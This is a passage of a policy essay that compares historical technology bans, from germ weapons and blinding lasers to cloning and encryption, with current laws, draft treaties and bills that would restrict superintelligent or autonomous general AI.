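| US pathogen research | Unclear: experts dispute which work is dangerous | Partly: some tuberculosis studies stopped | No: five sets of rules since 2014 |
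| 14-day embryo limit | Yes, but untested before 2016 | Yes: early embryo research continued | Mostly: embryo models may fall outside it |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes, but hardly tested | Mostly: research cloning legal in some countries | Mostly: Britain patched its law once |
| Heritable editing | Mostly: three known children | Mostly: laboratory editing legal in many places | Yes: transfer to a womb is easy to define |
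| Blinding lasers | Yes: no known use in war | Yes: armies kept their other lasers | Yes, though dazzling weapons come close |

Permitted uses survived at least partly in every case. How well the bans themselves held, shown in the first column, varies much more, and a good definition does not guarantee success. The Biological Weapons Convention's definition never needed fixing, yet the Soviet Union violated the treaty on a huge scale. Something other than careful drafting must explain why some banned things stayed rare.

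### What outsiders can see, and what they would learn

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Distinguishability also depends on how engineers develop the technology, how armies deploy it, and how quickly somebody could convert a civilian version to military use.

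The other feature is integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection would reveal. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about many other military and commercial products, while an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks. Integration becomes a problem when governments need inspections to catch cheating but those inspections would expose too much else.

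The study covers 24 weapons technologies. Some of them changed over time, so it counts 29 episodes in all.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles after 1970 and on early space weapons |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | States need inspections and can tolerate them | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
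| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary | 16 | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | States need inspections but cannot tolerate them | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

The best evidence for this theory comes from comparing missiles with anti-satellite weapons, because the same two governments negotiated over both. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States wanted inspectors to tell the two programmes apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

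By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American analysts could now tell the two apart without visiting the sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in the SALT talks the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s American officials were confident that they would notice a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban such weapons without providing for inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a banned weapon. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way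 for the Soviets to check. Both countries' armed forces and many businesses had also come to depend on satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could "create an unacceptable risk".

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union failed between 1978 and 1989. Poor relations can't fully explain the failure, because the two governments signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

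The theory explains biological and chemical weapons less well. Vaynman and Volpe rate the two technologies the same. In both cases, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, armies in general use the technology little, and the civilian economy uses it very widely. Yet only the chemical treaty got inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe explain this by noting that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, was used to government inspection and had few valuable secrets left, whereas biotechnology companies had many and fought hard to protect them. That is plausible, but it relies on the age of an industry and its habits of secrecy, which their two main measures do not capture.

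The biological treaty gave Western governments a promise to hold Moscow to once defectors had described the Soviet programme, so one study goes too far when it judges the treaty flawed and suggests that having no treaty might have been better. Its explanation of why the treaty exists is more useful. American officials signed an agreement they could not check because they saw little military value in germ weapons, thought hardly anyone wanted them, and assumed that Soviet leaders would have little reason to cheat.

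The study is also less useful for understanding bans within one country. It classes machine guns as easy to distinguish because they have never had a civilian use. That is true of an army's heavy machine guns, but American police encounter ordinary pistols that a small, hidden part has turned into machine guns.

### Demand and infrastructure

Sandberg proposes that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority can make the decision and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to do so, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

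American law on online gambling shows the value of a single point of enforcement. A 2006 act stopped American banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Some players got around the act, but it still kept a large market aimed at Americans from growing. Britain has a similar advantage with embryo research because one regulator licenses the laboratories.

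Sandberg does not say whether a ban needs all three conditions, but the cases suggest that one can be enough. Demand for nuclear weapons has been strong, and no single authority controls them, but making the material for them takes a large industrial effort. Cloning a person takes only a well-equipped fertility clinic, but few people want a clone. Export controls on encryption met none of the conditions, because copying was free, businesses wanted the product, and hundreds of foreign suppliers offered it.

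The infrastructure a technology needs can also shrink, as it did for machine guns when people became able to print conversion parts at home.

Low demand does not explain every case of restraint. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises work by the research group AI Impacts on valuable technologies that people declined to pursue or pursued slowly. One of Jeffrey Heninger's three case studies for the project covers geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.

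The second case is nuclear power, which some countries have banned or regulated so heavily that they lose tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives that cleaner air would save. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics boards have little reason to approve these trials, since people will blame them if a trial goes wrong but not if a vaccine arrives late.

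Geoengineering and nuclear power are looser precedents than a treaty. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* acknowledges that no law explicitly bans geoengineering. The restrictions on nuclear power stopped a technology that many people consider benign. Still, these cases show that governments and professions can hold back something valuable for decades.

Restricting a technology can also reduce demand for it. Reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction in the United States. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, costs rose, and fewer customers wanted reactors. Today's weak demand for American reactors therefore doesn't show that the restrictions hardly mattered.

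### Treaties without inspectors

Inspections do not appear to decide whether bans hold, since most arms treaties have no independent checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves without verification. At the third, members can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them. The fourth and largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the treaties, has no oversight.

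States reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements require rivals to trust each other at a time when both feel vulnerable, and that this time has passed.

Wan and colleagues call the missing oversight a political choice, but some treaties did not need inspectors because their members could monitor each other without them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships without providing for inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its heavy guns and armour. Wan and colleagues even list the SALT talks among the achievements of independent inspection, although the United States had stopped asking for inspections by then.

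The Uppsala analysis also does not compare how well states complied at each level, so it cannot show whether inspectors make a ban more likely to hold. The cases in the table are mixed. Syria kept chemical weapons despite the strongest inspection system of any ban of its kind, while no state has used blinding lasers in war, even though the protocol against them has no inspections.

Inspectors make the most difference when someone wants to cheat and could plausibly pass the work off as civilian. Iraq accepted intrusive inspection only after losing a war, as Germany had after the First World War. In Germany, Allied inspectors had to decide which factory machines were for making arms. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and civilian goods, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits.

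### Stigma and the ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often credit moral revulsion for successful bans, and the ban on blinding lasers is one of their best examples. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how that ban came about. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments ignored the idea because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

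By 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to mass production. A Chinese company, Norinco, was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" with a leaflet that advertised its ability to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to receive a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. At a preparatory meeting that January, the United States was the only country to oppose a new treaty on them.

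The Red Cross had been campaigning with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch published a critical report on the American lasers in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called this a reversal of a 22-year-old policy. States adopted the ban six weeks later. *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998) reports that when the ban took effect in 1998, the Red Cross said it was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it in battle.

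This sequence is good evidence that public pressure can get a ban adopted, since the American position changed in eight months while the technology stayed much the same. It is weaker evidence that stigma made the ban last. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggests only that stigma "may have contributed" to the absence of these weapons, including in countries that never joined the ban.

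Armies also gave up very little. The Red Cross had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments refused. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and exempts blindness that results incidentally from other military uses. Soldiers could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol bans using and transferring the weapons, but not developing or stockpiling them.

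Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the blinding laser ban by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, since no member had violated it and no state had used the weapon in war. She attributes its success largely to its narrow scope and to the alternatives armies had, such as lasers that dazzle people temporarily and can often do the same job. Armies also had a selfish reason to agree to the ban. A blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so any country that built them first would soon have faced enemies who had them too.

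The law bans blinding lasers but still permits lasers that burn people to death, an anomaly that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* discusses. Revulsion alone does not easily explain this difference. Crootof's explanation fits better, since states were willing to give up the blinding weapon but wanted to keep their options open on the lethal one.

Stigma has restrained scientists, who depend on colleagues and funders, more reliably than it has restrained governments. Soviet leaders and Bashar al-Assad responded to the taboo on their weapons mainly by lying about them. Even among scientists, a taboo can weaken quickly. In 2006 the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with aerosols, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, according to Korzekwa.

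### Where the explanations conflict

The biological weapons treaty and the laser protocol both lack inspectors, but only the biological treaty was massively violated. The most likely reason is that Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons and could hide the work in a drug industry, whereas no government badly needed to blind soldiers permanently. A ban can work without inspectors if there is little demand for what it prohibits, but the American officials who assumed in 1972 that this was true of germ weapons were wrong about the Soviet Union.

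An American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear facilities but could not usually tell what was happening inside without inspections. His remark is consistent with both Sandberg, who treats the technology's large, specialised plants as an advantage for enforcement, and Vaynman and Volpe, who class the technology as hard to distinguish because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors know where to go because the plants are visible, and governments can let them in with less risk of exposing other military secrets because the technology has few other military uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but they raised no concern about secrets beyond the nuclear industry.

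That combination explains the nuclear record better than demand or stigma does, though American pressure also mattered a great deal. It may help less if enrichment plants get easier to hide, and inspectors already don't know exactly where Iran's newest plant is.

Low demand best explains why the bans on cloning and blinding lasers held. The ease of copying encryption is enough to explain why the limits on it failed. The 14-day limit is harder to explain because it has faced a real test only since 2016. Law backs it in some countries and professional norms in others, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

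### The selection problem

Governments find it easiest to ban things that few people want. Any list of successful bans will therefore include many technologies that would have stayed rare anyway, and may make bans look more effective than they are.

Imagine 100 dangerous technologies, of which 80 are in low demand and 20 are in high demand. Governments manage to ban 40 of the low-demand technologies, and 36 of those bans hold. They manage to ban 2 of the high-demand technologies, and 1 of those bans holds. A historian who studied only the bans would find that 37 out of 42 had held, a success rate of 88 per cent. But governments would have restrained only 1 of the 20 high-demand technologies, or 5 per cent.

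The numbers are invented, but research on real bans suggests the same bias. Crootof combined her own list of traits that successful weapons bans share with a similar list by the legal scholar Sean Watts. Several traits on the combined list describe weapons that states can easily do without. The first trait listed is "The weapon is ineffective." Others are that armies have other ways to achieve a similar result and that no army has yet integrated the weapon into its forces.

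Vaynman and Volpe reduce the problem by including failed negotiations and technologies that states never managed to limit. They also leave out technologies such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, which governments had little reason to restrict by treaty. Including these would have made the theory look more successful than it is, because the lack of a treaty would have counted as support even though nobody had tried to negotiate one.

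The main reply to the selection problem is that people have given up some very valuable things. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases that Heninger investigated and adds plausible ones that AI Impacts has not studied, including genetic engineering of humans, fracking and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If geoengineering really is worth trillions of dollars a year, then societies do sometimes restrain what they want.

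But a technology can be valuable to society without strongly tempting anyone to pursue it. Korzekwa's biggest doubt is about who could have captured the benefits. A company that defied its regulators to run a challenge trial might have saved many lives, but it would have earned little of that value and might have destroyed its business. A country that gives up nuclear power pays more for electricity, but it does not usually give a rival a military advantage. These cases are therefore poor guides to a technology that would directly reward whoever built it first.

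Nuclear weapons are the best answer to the selection problem because the states that renounced them could have used the power themselves. Sweden and Taiwan both gave up a serious interest in them, though money and American pressure were major reasons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all kept their weapons. Strong states can therefore help keep a technology from others who want it, but there is much less evidence that they will give it up themselves.

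## How AI rules and proposals draw the line

Proposals to ban superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up a technology both want, which strong states have seldom done. Before they could agree, someone would have to define what the ban covers. The European Union already bans certain uses of AI, but the broader bans are so far only drafts and public appeals. These proposals borrow most of the methods that earlier laws used for germs, uranium and guns.

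### Banned uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treats them worse in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Another is using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may therefore sell emotion-detecting software to a hospital for treating patients, but not to an employer that wants to track its staff's moods.

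Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the AI Act bans by purpose, but it lists the banned purposes rather than the permitted ones. Lawmakers therefore have to amend the act each time they want to ban another use. In 2026 they moved to add AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Authorities have been able to fine violators of the EU AI Act's prohibitions since August 2025, by up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the enforcement record is short. The prohibitions apply to selling, deploying and using AI but not to training it, and none of them would stop a company from building a superintelligence. The act also exempts military systems.

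### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre defines the dangerous form of AI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He objects to defining it as "human-level" because that leaves open which humans and which abilities. A self-driving car falls outside his definition because it is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being very capable, and a brilliant question-answering system can be general but passive. He would permit all three, and he uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that avoid the full combination and stay under human control.

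*How to not build AGI*, by Aguirre, proposes starting with strict liability for companies whose systems combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and in some cases criminal liability for their executives. A developer could escape the strict liability by demonstrating that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre expects most companies to decide that full AGI isn't worth the risk. Licensing would follow, and regulators would refuse to allow inherently unsafe systems.

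This definition has the same weakness as the 2017 American framework for pathogens, which required a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A system that lacks one of the properties could still be dangerous. For example, a passive system could tell a person how to make a weapon. Aguirre would regulate such systems, but more lightly.

He does propose one outright prohibition, a cap on computing power. No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that the cap would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit were quite low.

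### Counting operations and chips

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Activity | Limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 operations |
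| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Any training above 10^22 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Running a group of AI chips | Must be in a monitored facility if it exceeds 16 H100s or their equivalent |

The treaty's ban would apply to new models well behind today's best, including any that took as much computation to train as DeepSeek-R1. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would protect specialised applications such as self-driving cars. By comparison, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations only to decide which general models carry extra safety duties.

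These limits closely resemble the ones Iran accepted in 2015. They restrict a measurable input, and several of them have to work together. The chip limit is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored hardware too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about 73 days to reach 10^23, the cap on further training of an existing model. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing illegal training of large new models than illegal further training of existing ones.

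More efficient training methods would also weaken the limits. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After three more years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using only about 4 × 10^22, which the treaty would allow under monitoring. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, much as the 2015 agreement restricted Iran's work on advanced centrifuges. It accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but treats it as the only way to keep the threshold effective.

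### Bans defined by what a system could do

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement defines what it would ban by the result, as the American rules on pathogens do, and sets no threshold and lists no banned methods. Lawmakers would have to work out how to recognise that result in advance.

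On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Anyone who develops one intentionally or recklessly could face life imprisonment.

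Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to record who uses it and report their total capacity. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a system's ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: hack, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology. The draft would also make it a crime to try to automate AI research. The home secretary could add to each list by regulation, much as the chemical weapons treaty's members can amend its schedules.

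Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the draft makes no exception for protective work, and intending to bring benefits "of any kind" is no defence. A security company could be committing the main offence if it deliberately made an AI system much better at hacking autonomously, even if its aim was to find flaws before criminals did.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government said this one was not the "right approach", though it was considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill anyway (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second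 reading was scheduled for 13 November.

An American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced five days before the British one also defines superintelligence by ability. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. California's pistol law likewise covers pistols that criminals can easily convert into machine guns. But the bill's threshold is much lower than superintelligence as most people use the word, and it might cover models already on sale, depending on which humans and tasks a court chose for comparison.

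### A chatbot that becomes an agent

Suppose a company trained a very capable general model before any of these rules took effect, and now sells it as a chatbot that only answers questions. A small firm then writes software that gives the model a goal, lets it browse the web, run programs and spend money, and feeds the results back so it can choose its next step. The model's weights have not changed, but it can now work for days on its own.

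| Rule or proposal | The chatbot | The same model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices | Legal unless someone uses it for a listed practice | The same |
| Aguirre's three properties | Passive, so eligible for lighter liability | Strict liability if it is now highly autonomous |
| Draft treaty's training limits | Legal, as an existing model | Legal, because nobody has trained it further |
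| October 2025 statement | Not covered | Not covered unless it is superintelligent |
| British draft bill | Probably legal | Possibly a crime, if a listed skill has improved |
| American bill | Banned if easy to turn into a system with broad human-level ability | Banned if it has that ability |

The draft treaty's training limits don't cover the small firm's change because they apply only to computation that alters a model's weights. As with highly enriched uranium, most of the work is already done, since the company completed the expensive training before the treaty existed. The treaty separately bans any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, however it was built, but an inspector counting operations would have no reason to suspect this one.

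Aguirre's definition covers the change because the software supplies the missing property. The liability he proposes would apply to anyone who creates or operates a dangerous system, and an injured party could seek full damages from any of them. The original developer might therefore have to pay for damage caused by what a customer added, which would give it a reason to control how customers use the model. But a court would first have to decide how much autonomy counts as "high". An agent that needs approval for every purchase is clearly less autonomous than one that never needs it, but most commercial agents would fall somewhere in between.

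The British draft comes closest to describing what the software did. Under the draft, a system has a listed skill only if it can use that skill with little or no human direction, and the firm's software removes the need for that direction. If the model became markedly better at hacking on its own, the firm would be presumed to have taken a substantial risk, even if it only wanted an agent to do its accounts. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

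### Outcome or precursor

Lawyers who work on AI disagree about whether a ban should name the outcome people fear or the steps that lead to it. Those who favour naming the steps argue that a ban on "AI that could cause human extinction" gives a court nothing to measure until it is too late. They also expect companies to hire lawyers to find the limits of any vague rule, as multinationals do with tax, and to treat fines as a business expense. They would rather ban specific abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, and enforce the ban before anyone is harmed.

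The lawyers who would accept a broader rule answer that courts already apply imprecise standards, including in murder trials, where the verdict can depend on the defendant's intent. Some point to Japan's tax authority, which they say is willing to penalise schemes that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Developers could also design around a precise list of banned abilities, as Nvidia did around the limits on chips. No one yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so a list written now might omit the method that eventually works.

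The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons themselves. Inspectors use the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a benchmark, but it doesn't legally limit how much a country may own. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a broad ban, which covered Novichok from the start, with lists for inspectors. Advocates of drawing the line for AI at precursors often say that nuclear law bans specific quantities of material instead of "weapons that might end humanity", which is only partly right.

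Both approaches belong in the same law, and the British bill and the draft treaty each combine them. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation would be presumed to have been trying to build a superintelligence. Prosecutors would not need to prove what the company planned, just as they do not need to prove what someone planned to do with an undeclared stock of nerve agent.

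### How a ban would end

The October 2025 statement would lift its prohibition once there was a scientific consensus on safety, but it doesn't say who would decide when that has happened. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none stated the conditions under which its goal would be met and the whole treaty would end. Their provisions on ending mostly covered a country that wanted to leave early.

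That gap mattered less for germ weapons, because the countries that banned them never expected to want them back. A ban on superintelligence that is meant to last only until safety is shown needs a test of safety. Without one, it could continue long after the danger had passed, or end because a new government had lost patience. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the wording of any test without making their systems safe. Finke adds that opponents of AI could also cheat, for example by staging accidents to keep a ban in place.

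The draft treaty suggests conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and a consensus that the methods work, but leaves the details open. Finke rates conditions based on progress in safety as the most accurate kind, though harder to verify than a fixed date. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and writing the conditions for relaxing them later. An agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. The American pause on funding certain virus experiments in 2014 worked similarly, and it lasted years longer than planned.

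If governments had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the limits for another two years or let them end. A country that wanted to resume development could therefore refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse without anyone having shown that superintelligence was safe. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the United States and China could each veto changes to the training limits, so the limits would stay if the two countries disagreed about whether the danger had passed.

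## Whether the record supports a ban on autonomous general AI

The argument that earlier bans support a ban on autonomous general AI depends on five claims:

1. States have given up technologies that they wanted and could have built.
2. Lawmakers can define the dangerous form of AI well enough to enforce a ban on it.
3. The permitted forms of AI provide most of what people want.
4. Turning permitted AI into prohibited AI takes long enough for somebody to notice.
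5. States can detect violations at a price they are willing to pay.

A ban might still be worth trying if one of these were false, but its supporters would have less reason to cite history as evidence that it could work.

### Giving up something a state wants

South Africa is the best example of a state giving up a technology it wanted and could build. It made nuclear weapons and later dismantled them voluntarily (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Sweden and Taiwan ended their nuclear weapons programs before building a bomb. But none of the three was a great power, and a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China.

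*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The bans that great powers have accepted fit this finding. The United States renounced biological weapons when it had thousands of nuclear weapons, and armies that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. It is hard to think of a substitute for an AI that outperforms people at nearly every task.

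According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the multilateral approach with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms on use. In the nuclear case, a few states kept the weapons and helped stop others from getting them. That is a precedent for limiting who has superintelligence rather than for banning it.

Supporters of a ban reply that this comparison wrongly treats superintelligence as a prize. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide, and that a leader who understood this would want a treaty and help enforce it. The page concedes that a reckless government might build one anyway if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

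This reply makes the claim depend on what leaders come to believe, and the historical record is little help in judging that. Vermeer notes that descriptions of an AI catastrophe are less detailed than Cold War scenarios for nuclear war. People had also seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he doubts that AI will ever inspire the same public fear.

The great powers did not give up the bomb even after Hiroshima. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. One explanation for the Soviet Union's refusal is that it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

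The Baruch Plan is an imperfect test, because a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without being destroyed by them. A government that expected a superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have a reason for restraint that Stalin lacked. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop.

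### Defining the dangerous form

The Chemical Weapons Convention best supports the claim that lawmakers can define the dangerous form of AI. Its broad ban covered Novichok from the start, and its lists gave inspectors specific chemicals to check for.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion) that governments cannot ban something that does not exist. He adds that no clear test separates superintelligence from today's AI, or research that leads to it from research that does not. He thinks an effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

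Kaplan's point about existence is easy to answer. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, and many countries prohibit human cloning although nobody has verified a human clone. His point about the missing test is much stronger, because a cloning law can name one physical step, the transfer of an embryo to a womb, while nobody knows which step in AI development would produce a superintelligence.

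One response is to limit computing power, which developers need and inspectors can count. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer this to a limit based on tests of a model's abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. The computing power used to train the leading models had grown 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years, so a low enough limit would probably have stopped most of them, but it would also have stopped many harmless ones.

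Lawmakers could instead permit general AI and require developers to leave out its most dangerous abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

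According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company measured the effect by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

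The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A company willing to sacrifice more coding ability might have achieved more, so this one attempt is not conclusive. But hacking and programming draw on much of the same knowledge, so even a willing developer would find it hard to obey a law that banned the first and allowed the second.

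The Kimi result is less of a problem for Aguirre's definition, which restricts the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A regulator applying it would not have to separate a model's good skills from its bad ones. But restricting the whole combination gives up more of what people want.

### What people would keep

Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent for keeping a technology's benefits. Dozens of countries run reactors without having nuclear weapons, and electricity companies have no use for them.

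Kaplan objects that a ban would block the tools people need most. An AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses. He also expects self-driving vehicles to prevent 80 to 90 per cent of the harm from road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year.

Kaplan's examples do more to support a partial ban than to undermine it. The draft treaty on superintelligence would still allow self-driving cars and other specialised systems. He also reports that his Stanford colleagues in fields from physics to history say AI is transforming their work, and he attributes this to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". People could keep those gains without a superintelligence. His example of a universal vaccine is a better objection to the ban, because nobody knows whether a specialised system could design one.

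A more serious difficulty is that many businesses want the restricted combination. A company that sells AI workers needs a system that can handle many kinds of task for hours without supervision. Moonshot promoted Kimi K3.1 Pro partly with its score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent on the same test. Developers are competing to build more capable agents, and each improvement brings their products closer to meeting Aguirre's definition.

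Governments could set the line high enough to leave today's agents legal. Users would then keep what they have but miss improvements that might have come later. The draft treaty's supporters accept that it would mean giving up some benefits, and people would notice that loss more as the years passed. Reactor owners never faced an equivalent loss, because a better bomb would not have made their electricity cheaper.

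Permitted AI plausibly offers most people most of what they want today, but this is much less plausible for the companies and armed forces that would lobby against a ban.

### Time to notice

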